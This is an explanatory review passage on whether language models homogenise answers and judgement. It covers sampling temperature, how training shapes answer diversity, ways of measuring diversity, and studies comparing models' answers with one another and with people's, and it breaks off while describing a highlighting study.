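# Whether language models homogenise judgement and favour conventional answers

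## What would it mean for a language model to homogenise judgement?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. In research on these systems, "homogenisation" means that their answers to an open question resemble one another more than people's answers would. The familiar worry is about stories and jokes, but homogenisation could also affect judgement on questions of policy, business or money where several options are defensible and nobody yet knows which is best.

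*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found that when 105 models had to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak", whereas 31% of people put oak first. This uniformity does no harm when any tree is a correct answer. But suppose someone asks an assistant where to put spare savings, and it recommends a low-fee fund that tracks the whole stock market. That may well be good advice, but the saver cannot tell whether the model gave that answer a probability of 95% or 40%, so a contested question can look settled. If a second assistant recommends the same fund, its agreement is weaker support than agreement between two advisers with separate experience, because Parikh's results suggest that different assistants draw their answers from nearly the same distribution. And if they all favour whatever is usual, an option that suits this saver better, such as paying off an expensive loan, may never come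 up. Answers about trees cannot establish that models behave this way when asked about money.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it.

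An operator can change the probabilities before the draw with a setting called temperature, T. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule, which is to raise each probability to the power 1/T, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5% to the four possible answers to a question, each a single token. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025. It then divides each by their sum, 0.435, which gives about 83, 14, 2 and 0.6%.

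| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| 1 | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 14% | 2% | 0.6% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature never changes the ranking of the answers, but it widens the gaps between their probabilities. A is 12 times as likely as D at temperature 1 and 144 times as likely at 0.5. Close to zero, every run returns the modal answer, which is the most frequent one.

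Raising the temperature does not always make longer answers more varied, because the software applies the rule to one token at a time and not to whole answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a higher temperature reduces variety. Suppose that at temperature 1, nine answers in ten begin with a word that leads to one of a thousand equally likely stories, while one in ten begins with a word that always leads to the same stock refusal. At temperature 2, the odds in favour of the story word fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so the refusal makes up 25% of answers. The stories were already equally likely, so the higher temperature cannot make them more varied, and overall variety falls.

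High temperatures also make errors more likely. Grammar and sense rule out most tokens at any given point, and flattening the probabilities raises the chance of all those tokens. In the simplified case that Verine and colleagues analyse, coverage of the text people would write often rises a little with temperature, then falls.

Users of many current models cannot adjust the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a user sends, and 47 of Parikh's 105 models varied as much as before when the request specified temperature 0. For such models, the "temperature 1" reported in a paper is the temperature requested, which may not be the temperature the model used.

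### What training does to the spread of answers

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and drawing from that distribution is different from always choosing the likeliest word. People who argue that a model must give conventional answers because it predicts the likeliest next word confuse the two. Pretraining, the first stage of training, penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Verine and colleagues note that minimising this penalty is equivalent to minimising a standard measure of the gap between the model's distribution and that of the text.

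The four answers show why the penalty discourages exaggeration. If the training text splits 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent, a model that reproduces the split has an average penalty of 1.49 bits per answer. A model that had learned the sharpened version, 83, 14, 2 and 0.6 percent, would average 1.78 bits, because its penalty is a little lower when the answer is A but much higher when it is C or D.

Sampling at temperature 1 from a well-fitted model reproduces the spread of ideas the model learned, so an idea that takes up 5% of the relevant training text comes up about one time in twenty. If a model produces common ideas more often than they appear in that text, something else must be causing this.

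A model that is faithful to its training text may still not reflect public opinion. If nine articles in ten recommend index funds, it will recommend them nine times in ten, whatever the public thinks. Real models are also not perfectly faithful. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) took openings of three to five tokens from the training data of three open model families and compared the models' short continuations with the real ones. For the OLMo family, the real continuations had the variety of about 339 distinguishable outputs, while the model's had about 297 when sampled without any sharpening, a shortfall of around 12%. The shortfall was about 8% for the other two families. When OLMo always took the likeliest token, its shortfall rose to about 35%. The shortfalls under plain sampling are small compared with the gap between 31%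 and 95% in the "oak" example.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is not yet an assistant. If asked where to put one's savings, it may continue with a second question, as a forum post might. Post-training is everything that turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days the team spent on its large reasoning model.

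Post-training there began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The team then used preference tuning, which takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one. (Other developers use scores from human raters, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict such ratings.) The team finished with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well, for instance on mathematics problems with a known solution.

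None of these stages trains the model to match the spread of the original text. Supervised fine-tuning still trains it to imitate, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of answers, and preference tuning replaces imitation with selection among answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that base models are often calibrated, meaning that claims they rate as 60% likely turn out true about 60% of the time, while post-trained models may lose this calibration. Post-training is therefore an obvious possible cause of homogenisation. However, comparing a base model with the assistant built from it does not perfectly isolate the effect of post-training. The Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so even their base model had already seen some of what an assistant is supposed to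 produce.

### Concentration, agreement and conventionality

"Models all give the same boring answer" packs three claims into one sentence, and each needs its own evidence.

Concentration is how much of a set of responses falls on a few answers. If one model is asked the savings question a hundred times and names the index fund in ninety replies, its answers are concentrated. Cross-model agreement is how often different models give the same answer. Conventionality is how far the favoured answer is the typical, established, safe or fashionable one. Judging that requires a standard from outside the models, such as what advisers usually recommend or which policy is already in place.

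A model can give the same answer every time without agreeing with other models. In Parikh's one-word answers, Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while other models favoured cheddar. If every model had its own fixed favourite, a person would get variety only by using several models.

For gemstones, by contrast, no single answer dominated. Diamond made up 30% of the pooled answers, sapphire 27%, ruby 21% and emerald 14%. Nearly all the answers were stones that jewellers commonly sell, so they were conventional without being very concentrated.

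When models were asked to pick any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", which is remarkable agreement on a word that is rare in ordinary text. The choice is eccentric by the standard of everyday usage, but it could well be a cliché among words people call beautiful. The 46% figure can't settle which standard to use.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that homogeneity is a comparative property. Two replies to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even when their ideas differ. A similarity score must therefore be compared with a null, the value it would take if the claimed effect were absent.

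Even if all three claims hold for some question, the favoured answer may still be the right one. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort requests into eight kinds and argue that whether sameness is good or bad depends on the kind of request. Every model should give the same answer when asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country. When asked to name any Spanish-speaking country, models can give different correct answers. When they give advice, the differences that matter are in the views they express.

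When a judgement is uncertain, there may be a best option, but nobody can look it up. Giving the same answer every time can still be the better policy. A model that puts the chance of some claim at 80% serves its users better by always answering "probably" than by answering "yes" four times in five and "no" the fifth. Similarly, if an index fund is the best choice for nine savers in ten and a single alternative is best for the tenth, a model that recommends the fund to everybody is right for 90% of them. A model that picks at random, recommending the fund nine times in ten and the alternative otherwise, is right for only 82%. Random variety in a single piece of advice mostly adds error, but variety helps when it follows differences between people or their circumstances, or when somebody is going to choose from several proposals.

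### Early reports

Much of the discussion goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), an online essay that compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. At temperature 1, the tuned model gave nearly the same reply to "are bugs real?" every time, saying that the question has no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When prompted for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The tuned model strongly favoured one number, often 97, with a probability that ranged from about 10% to 70% depending on the wording of the prompt.

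Janus borrowed the name "mode collapse" from a common fault in an older kind of generative network. In a language model, it means a loss of variety, with nearly all the probability going to one or a few answers. Raising the temperature did not undo it. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the stock reply became less common. The collapse did not occur with every prompt, though. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, the tuned model's random numbers were fairly evenly distributed.

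Almost from the beginning, people disagreed about which stage of training causes mode collapse. In the essay's original title, Janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning that uses a reward model. Janus later added a correction, because OpenAI had instead trained text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning it on highly rated samples. An early reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in that fine-tuned model than in models trained by reinforcement learning.

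A few months later, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) found the same thing by accident while repeating psychology experiments on GPT-3.5. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* reports that the replies to several questions about politics, economic preference and morals hardly varied at all, although the temperature was 1. The researchers called this the "correct answer" effect. *Do LLMs diminish diversity of thought?*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about the paper, highlighted the choice between $50 and a kiss from a film star, where the model chose the kiss 100 times out of 100.

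Both reports are about concentration, and each found it in a model from a single company, so neither shows whether models from different companies agree. Their evidence on conventionality is mixed. "There is no one answer" is a very safe reply, but 97 is not an obviously conventional number, and the kiss is hardly the prudent choice. On politics, nearly every run of GPT-3.5 chose the conservative label, but when Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, nearly every run chose the liberal one.

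## How is the diversity of answers measured?

When a model picks the same option 100 times out of 100, as GPT-3.5 did with the film star's kiss, that count is enough to describe the result. Most results vary more and need a statistic to summarise them. Some measures count how often each answer occurs, so a researcher must first decide which replies count as the same answer. Others compare the texts directly, which avoids that decision but lets wording affect the score.

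### Counting answers

Suppose ten runs of the savings question produce eight recommendations of an index fund, one of a savings account and one of paying off a loan. The modal share is the proportion of replies that give the most common answer, here 80%. It is easy to read, but it doesn't reflect differences among the remaining replies, so it would still be 80% if those two had agreed with each other.

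Shannon entropy uses all the proportions:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For the split of 8, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.92 bits. Bits are hard to interpret, so researchers often convert entropy (H) into the effective number of answers, which is 2 to the power H, or e to the power H if they used natural logarithms. Here the effective number is 1.9, so the ten replies are about as varied as two equally common answers.

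| Split of ten replies | Modal share | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Chance that two random draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 80% | 0.72 | 1.6 | 32% |
| 8, 1, 1 | 80% | 0.92 | 1.9 | 34% |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 2.16 | 4.5 | 70% |
| ten different answers | 10% | 3.32 | 10 | 90% |

An effective number of answers near two can mean that responses split evenly between two answers or that one answer dominates with a few exceptions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore interpret it alongside the modal share, which is the fraction of responses that give the most common answer.

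Both measures also depend on the number of runs. The effective number is always 1 for one reply and at most 8 for eight replies. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time will be missing from about two out of three batches of eight runs.

### Deciding which replies are the same

Parikh avoided most of the difficulty by requiring one-word answers, merging plurals and spelling variants, and then matching the answers exactly. For longer replies, researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads each reply and labels its main idea. They then calculate the modal share and effective number from the labels.

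The effective number can depend heavily on the labelling rules. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 750 metaphors about time by what each compared time to, and 80.5% compared it to a river. But 132 replies offered several metaphors. The effective number was 6.23 when the researchers counted every metaphor offered, and 1.86 when they kept only the 617 replies that gave a single one. They also point out that there is no fixed standard for how fine the labels should be. Merging "ocean" and "tide" into "river" would lower the number, and splitting "river" into several kinds would raise it. An effective number is most useful for comparing sets of answers that the same judge labelled under the same rules.

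Judges can also be inconsistent. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, had a judge score the same items three times and found it consistent only 40% of the time. Sorting replies by idea is probably easier than scoring creativity, so judges may be more consistent at it, but researchers can't check this if they label the replies only once.

### Comparing the texts

The simplest text measure, distinct-n, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

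$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Distinct-1 divides the number of different words in a set of replies by the total number of words, so it measures variety in wording rather than in advice. "Buy an index fund" and "purchase some tracker shares" give nearly the same advice but get the maximum score of 1 because they share no words. The opposite recommendations "buy an index fund" and "sell an index fund" score 5/8. The ratio also tends to fall as replies get longer, because common words recur. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a correction that divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from as many random draws from the vocabulary.

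Embedding measures try to get at meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two texts' vectors equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and is near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Jain and colleagues measure the diversity of a pair of replies as one minus the cosine. For a larger set, the usual score is the average over all pairs.

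Rao's quadratic entropy combines the two approaches by weighting how common the answers are by how different they are:

$$Q = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here d is the distance between answers i and j. If every two different answers are at distance 1, Q is the chance that two random draws differ, which is the last column of the table above. A finer distance can put a stock fund and a bond fund closer to each other than either is to paying off a loan. If d is one minus the cosine and each of K replies counts as its own answer, the average pairwise cosine is 1 − QK/(K − 1), so it carries the same information as Q.

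Any such average can hide how the answers are distributed. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one component at a time, then checked whether 21 embedding measures ranked the sets correctly. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives, and the researchers advise against using it. Where it failed depended on the embedding model. Because the sentences covered many topics, the exact ranking of measures may differ for replies to a single question.

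### Wording and ideas

Embeddings reflect both what a reply says (its content) and how it says it (its form). The ten savings replies can illustrate this, with invented but plausible similarities. The eight index-fund replies differ so much in length, tone and layout that any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.75, while replies giving different advice have a similarity of 0.70. The average distance over the 45 pairs is then 0.27. A second set of ten replies contains five different recommendations, each given twice, but every reply uses the same short sentence with only the product changed. Replies with the same advice are identical, and those with different advice have a similarity of 0.80, so the average distance is 0.18. By this measure the first set is more diverse than the second, even though it has 1.9 effective ideas and the second has five.

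Parikh encountered this problem while piloting the census. An embedding measure of free-form replies ranked ernie-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, as the clearest outlier in content. Parikh read the replies and found that ernie-4.5 stood out because of its verbosity and formatting. When restricted to one-word answers, it was in the more conformist half of the 105 models, and every answer it gave was also given by at least one other model.

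To test whether diversity measures confuse form with content, Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write five replies with content as different as possible, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. A good measure of content diversity should separate the two kinds of set. Across three tasks, the correlation between score and kind of set was 0.33 to 0.57 for distinct-n, a measure of form, 0.59 to 0.77 for the best embedding measure, and 0.63 to 0.85 for human raters. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, found that measures of form gave high diversity scores even to randomly generated sentences.

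Embedding models have improved since 2020, but cosine similarity is still a rough guide to whether two answers share an idea. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to predict an LLM judge's verdict on whether two replies to the same question gave the same idea. For a typical question, a pair that shared an idea had a higher cosine similarity than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

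The choice of embedding can determine whether human writing looks more varied than model writing. The toolkit paper *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compares about 800 human essays with a similar number by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models, while with an embedding of style it was 0.348 and 0.089. The similar distances in meaning are only weak evidence that the models' ideas were as varied as people's, because essays on different topics are far apart in meaning whoever writes them.

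These faults matter less when researchers compare averages over many replies. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), judge scores and embedding scores for novelty had a rank correlation of 0.91 across 60 experimental conditions, and the n-gram measure agreed reasonably well with both. The measures agreed less on individual replies.

Limiting models to one-word answers removes differences in wording, but it can also change which answers they give. Parikh asked the questions again without the limit and found that "oak" still led by almost the same margin, but the favourite painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, probably because "Picasso" is a natural one-word answer. The ranking of models by how unusual their answers were also shifted, with a correlation of only 0.58 between the two versions. One-word answers also contain no argument, so the method cannot detect shared reasoning.

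### Comparing a model with people or with other models

The measures so far describe a single set of answers. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two, such as a model's distribution P and a human distribution R:

$$JS(P,R) = H\!\left(\frac{P+R}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(R)}{2}$$

The divergence, measured in bits, runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common. If people split 4, 3 and 3 on the savings question and the model's answers split 8, 1 and 1, the divergence is 0.12 bits. If people instead split 1, 8 and 1, with the savings account as their favourite, it is 0.45 bits, even though their answers are exactly as concentrated as the model's.

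A large divergence between models' answers and people's is not evidence of lost variety. When asked to name a country, 66% of the Americans in Parikh's human data named the United States. The models almost never did, and their most common answer made up only 31% of the total. The divergence is large here because the models' answers are less concentrated than people's.

Answer-choice surprisal, Parikh's main score, compares a model with other models. Leaving out small corrections, an answer's surprisal is minus the base-2 logarithm of its share among all other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of them scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3 bits. Parikh adds one to every count, so that an answer no other model gave has a high score and not an infinite one:

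$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n(a)+1}{N+V}$$

Here n(a) is the number of times other models gave answer a, N is the total number of their answers and V is the number of different answers. Average scores ranged from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Surprisal measures agreement between models, so it depends on which models are compared. It is a poor measure of a model's own variety, since a model that always answers "gouda" has none and still scores high. Random variation also raises the score, because a model that samples widely will sometimes give rare answers. Parikh therefore also calculated scores using only each model's most frequent answers. The score of WizardLM-2, an open model, fell from 3.04 to 1.95 bits, while Claude Fable 5's barely changed, from 1.76 to 1.81. This means WizardLM-2 was unusual largely because its answers varied, while Fable 5 was unusual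 largely because its most frequent answers were uncommon among other models.

### Variety within a model and between models

Suppose two models each answer the same question many times. If one always answers A and the other always answers B, the pooled answers are half A and half B. The pool is also about half A and half B if each model chooses A or B at random with equal probability.

Rao's quadratic entropy can tell the two cases apart. When every model contributes the same number of replies, the pooled value splits exactly:

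$$Q_{\text{pooled}} = Q_{\text{within}} + Q_{\text{between}}$$

The pooled value is 0.5 in both cases, but all of the variety is between models when each has a fixed favourite and within models when each alternates at random. For the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected on twelve topics, the average value within a model was 0.191 and the pooled value was 0.341, so a little over half of the measured variety was within single models. They measured variety with embeddings, so some of it is variety of wording.

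A model can give consistent answers to a repeated question and still disagree with other models. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to write out the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 American airports. The leading choices settled quickly as the researchers repeated the question, but Llama models of different sizes named the same top five less than 13% of the time. This result does not contradict Parikh's, because writing out probabilities is a different task from choosing an answer.

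A study with one sample per model cannot separate variation within a model from differences between models. The model in the earlier example gives four answers with probabilities of 60, 25, 10 and 5%. If a researcher asks two copies of it once each, the copies will give different answers 57% of the time, and the researcher may conclude that the "two models" have different views. Repeated samples from each copy would show that the distributions match.

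### Requested temperature

Of Parikh's 105 models, 47 ignored a request for temperature 0, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Parikh counted the request as honoured if the number of different answers per run fell by at least 0.05.

The count may be somewhat too high, because a model whose answers hardly vary can't become much less varied. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only about 1.2 different answers in eight runs at the normal setting, so it would probably have failed the test even if its provider had applied the requested setting.

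Setting the temperature to 0 changed the results for models that applied the setting. WizardLM-2's surprisal, for example, dropped to 0.94 bits, the lowest of any model in the re-run, so its most likely answers were very ordinary. For the 47 models that did not apply the setting, the re-run only repeated the original test. A paper that compares models "at temperature 0" may therefore be comparing one model's most likely answers with another's random samples.

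Even when changing the temperature affects a model's output, it may have little effect on the variety of ideas. When Tevet and Berant varied the temperature of the small models of the time, distinct-n tracked temperature more closely than human ratings of diversity did. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text.

### What a claim of homogenisation needs

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) shows how much a comparison with a null can change a result. The study compared what AI agents did when given the same task in different languages, and at first they seemed to keep 71–73% of their behaviour. To find out how much agreement arises by chance, the researchers shuffled the records so that each pair came from different tasks. They then corrected the observed agreement S for the chance level c:

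$$\kappa = \frac{S-c}{1-c}$$

After the correction, the agents had kept only 15–18%.

The null must also fit the claim. Replies to unrelated questions, for example, are too weak a baseline, and a dispute over whether a cosine similarity of 0.8 shows convergence depends on that choice. For the census, Parikh tested whether models simply echo common words. If models chose among the recorded answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, the favourite answer would make up 12% of answers on average, but it actually made up 63%.

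A noise floor is the difference that a measure shows when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) estimates it by having a judge compare two samples from the same source. The expected difference is zero even if the judge is biased, so any difference that appears is noise. Parikh did something similar with 41 models that answered the same questions in July and again in September and October. The divergence between the two rounds averaged 0.031 bits, close to the 0.028 bits between two random halves of the same answers, so the models' answers had not measurably drifted.

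The hardest requirement is a matched human baseline, in which people answer the same question, in the same words, under the same conditions. Small changes in wording can matter. "Diamond" made up 30% of the models' answers to "name a gemstone" but 88% when the request was for "a precious stone". Parikh re-ran six questions to match the human survey, whose participants were American undergraduates in about 2004. They listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used the first. With one vote per model, the effective number of answers across the 14 categories with full human data was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The gap is probably too large for these mismatches to explain fully, and a broader group of people might have varied even more.

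People differ from one another, so a model should not have to match a human sample perfectly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) recommends comparing one group of people with another to find the best score a model could reasonably reach.

New human baselines are becoming difficult to collect. In a small pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid crowd workers to answer three of the questions, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

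## Do models give the same answers to open-ended questions?

In a widely cited study, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on real chatbot queries and concluded that models repeat both themselves and one another. A later re-examination found that the study's measurements support a weaker conclusion, though some repetition remains. *Artificial Hivemind* also did not compare models' answers with people's. Studies that do have used narrower tasks, and they mostly find that people's answers vary more.

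### Repetition in answers to real queries

The researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and used GPT-4o to pick out queries with more than one acceptable answer. Of the roughly 26,000 queries it selected, 58% asked for creative content and 15% for ideas (a query could be in more than one category). The findings therefore apply more to writing than to decisions.

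For the main test, they chose 100 of these queries and sampled 50 replies to each from every model. They used temperature 1 and excluded the least likely tokens, a common practice that slightly reduces variety. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between a model's replies to the same query. Across the 25 models the paper covers in detail, this average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies to unrelated queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

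Replies from different models were nearly as similar. The average similarity for a pair of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two other models gave exactly the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, but both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and may share much of their training.

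In the paper's main example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 replies and saw two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

For each query, they also found the 50 replies most similar to each other and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from one model. On average, the 50 replies came from about eight models.

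### What survives the re-examination

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test in 2026 with 15 models, most of them newer. The river was the most common metaphor, at 80.5%, but the weaver, at 13.6%, was less common than both a sculptor and a pickpocket. They also had a language model label 2,150 replies from 43 of the models in the original study. The river appeared in 90.2% of these and weaving in 3.3%. The other replies used dozens of rarer comparisons.

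The two apparent clusters of ideas came from reducing the embeddings to a two-dimensional plot, which kept only 25–41% of the variation in the new data. Correcting this makes the replies look more concentrated on one idea.

Time is also an unusually favourable example, because single models repeated themselves more on it than on any of the eleven other topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, travel and food. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the replies that an LLM judge could classify, or 39% of all replies. Those are still large shares for one idea, but much less than 80%.

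The re-examination gives stronger reasons to doubt the similarity scores. Replies to unrelated queries are too weak a baseline, so the researchers looked at pairs of replies that answered the same query with different ideas, such as a river and a thief who steals hours. For 15 queries, they identified these pairs by having a language model label the ideas. The median similarity was 0.70, and 20% of the pairs scored above 0.8. For 50 queries, they identified the pairs by clustering the embeddings. The median was 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that two replies share an idea.

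Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In the original study, 61% of pairs of replies to the same query scored above 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The evidence for agreement between models is weaker. The least similar pairs of models averaged 0.71, about the same as two replies with different ideas, so their score is no reason to think they share ideas. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. If replies from all 25 models were thoroughly mixed, the 50 most similar would come from about 22 of them, so eight is closer to the result for fully distinct models. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers.

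The stricter comparison may be too strict. It uses only replies by models, and if models share a way of writing about a topic, their replies will look similar even when the ideas differ. Human replies that express different ideas might score well below 0.7, and the re-examination would then understate how alike the models are. However, the river has been a common metaphor for time since Heraclitus. If most people would also choose it, the models are reproducing human habits and haven't lost any variety.

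Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a month after the re-examination appeared. The revision keeps the 79% figure, the two clusters and the comparison with unrelated replies. Its 31,250 human ratings and preferences come from people who judged the models' replies but did not write their own. The researchers acknowledge that embeddings may miss some of the variation in creative writing.

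Neither side disputes that individual models repeat themselves. Across the 15 models in the re-examination, replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they leave open whether one exists.

### Agreement on one-word answers

Comparing short answers by exact match avoids the need for a similarity threshold. For the One-Word Census, Parikh gave 96 requests, such as "name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty developers, asking each model eight times per request, and collected about 78,000 valid answers. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of answers. The Sahara accounted for 99% of the answers for deserts, Everest for 96% for mountains and the hammer for 95% for tools.

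Most categories were less extreme. The median share for the top answer was 58%, and honesty, the top answer for virtues, had only 23%. Agreement was strongest in categories with one obvious example.

The 105 models are not independent, since many are successive versions from the same company. But the largest family alone, OpenAI's GPT with 16 models, can't account for the strongest results. Even if all 16 had always answered "oak", about 94% of the other models' answers would still have to be "oak" to produce the overall 95%. Small or unusual models don't explain the agreement either. The top answer's share averaged 64% among the 87 models from major companies and 56% among the other 18.

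When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second answer. Tesla made up 95% of the inventors they named other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrot. In these categories, a person who asks several assistants in the hope of a different view would mostly get the most common answer again, and otherwise usually the second most common.

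Reasoning before answering seems to increase agreement. Many recent models write out some reasoning first, and users can turn this off for 25 of those in the census. With reasoning off, the average surprisal of these models' answers rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, meaning their answers were rarer among other models. Surprisal rose for 22 of the 25.

The shared answer also depends on the language of the question. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports that models asked to pick any word in 44 languages settled on a default in each, but "serendipity" was the default only in English. The default was the word for "sun" in Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian, "peace" in Hebrew, Arabic and Amharic, and "cat" in Japanese and Polish. Models therefore agree in other languages as well as English, but not on the same word in every language.

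### Do people's answers vary more?

The census has human data for 20 of its categories. In 18 of them, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. The most common answer made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. Models also almost never gave some answers that were popular with people. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

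This is not a matched experiment, because each human answer is the first item on a longer list. The 20 categories also lean towards those with an obvious best example, since the models average 69% on them, compared with a median of 58% across all 96. For the six questions that Parikh reran in the human survey's wording, the figures come from only 44 models.

Each person also answered only once, while each model answered eight times. When only each model's most frequent answer was counted, the gap in the 14 categories with full human data was slightly larger, at 75% against 34%. But this method removes any variety within a model, so one random answer per model might be a fairer comparison with one answer per person.

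The same data are less clear on whether models favour conventional answers. 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person had also given, so the models were agreeing on familiar answers rather than inventing strange ones. But the models and the people had the same favourite in only 5 of the 14 categories.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave the same three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online. One task was to list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork. Another was to give a chain of up to 20 associations from a starting word, and the third was to name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The researchers preferred these tests to stories because the answers are short and follow a fixed format, so differences in style affect the comparison less.

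The models' answers were at least as original as people's when judged one at a time. But they were much more similar to one another than people's answers were, even when the researchers kept only seven models, each from a different company. Telling the models to be creative reduced this difference only a little.

Some participants may have used a chatbot, although the researchers removed 12 suspected bots. Chatbot use would have made the human answers more alike, so it cannot explain why they varied more than the models' answers. A more serious limitation is that the researchers embedded each set of answers as one text, so the scores also reflect the phrasing and number of answers, despite controls for structure. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

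*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) comes closer to studying judgement, because it concerns what matters in a text. Nakayashiki and Watanabe collected the passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents, on a platform that hides other readers' highlights by default. They then had 18 models rank every sentence in the same documents by importance, and kept the top fifth of each model's ranking.

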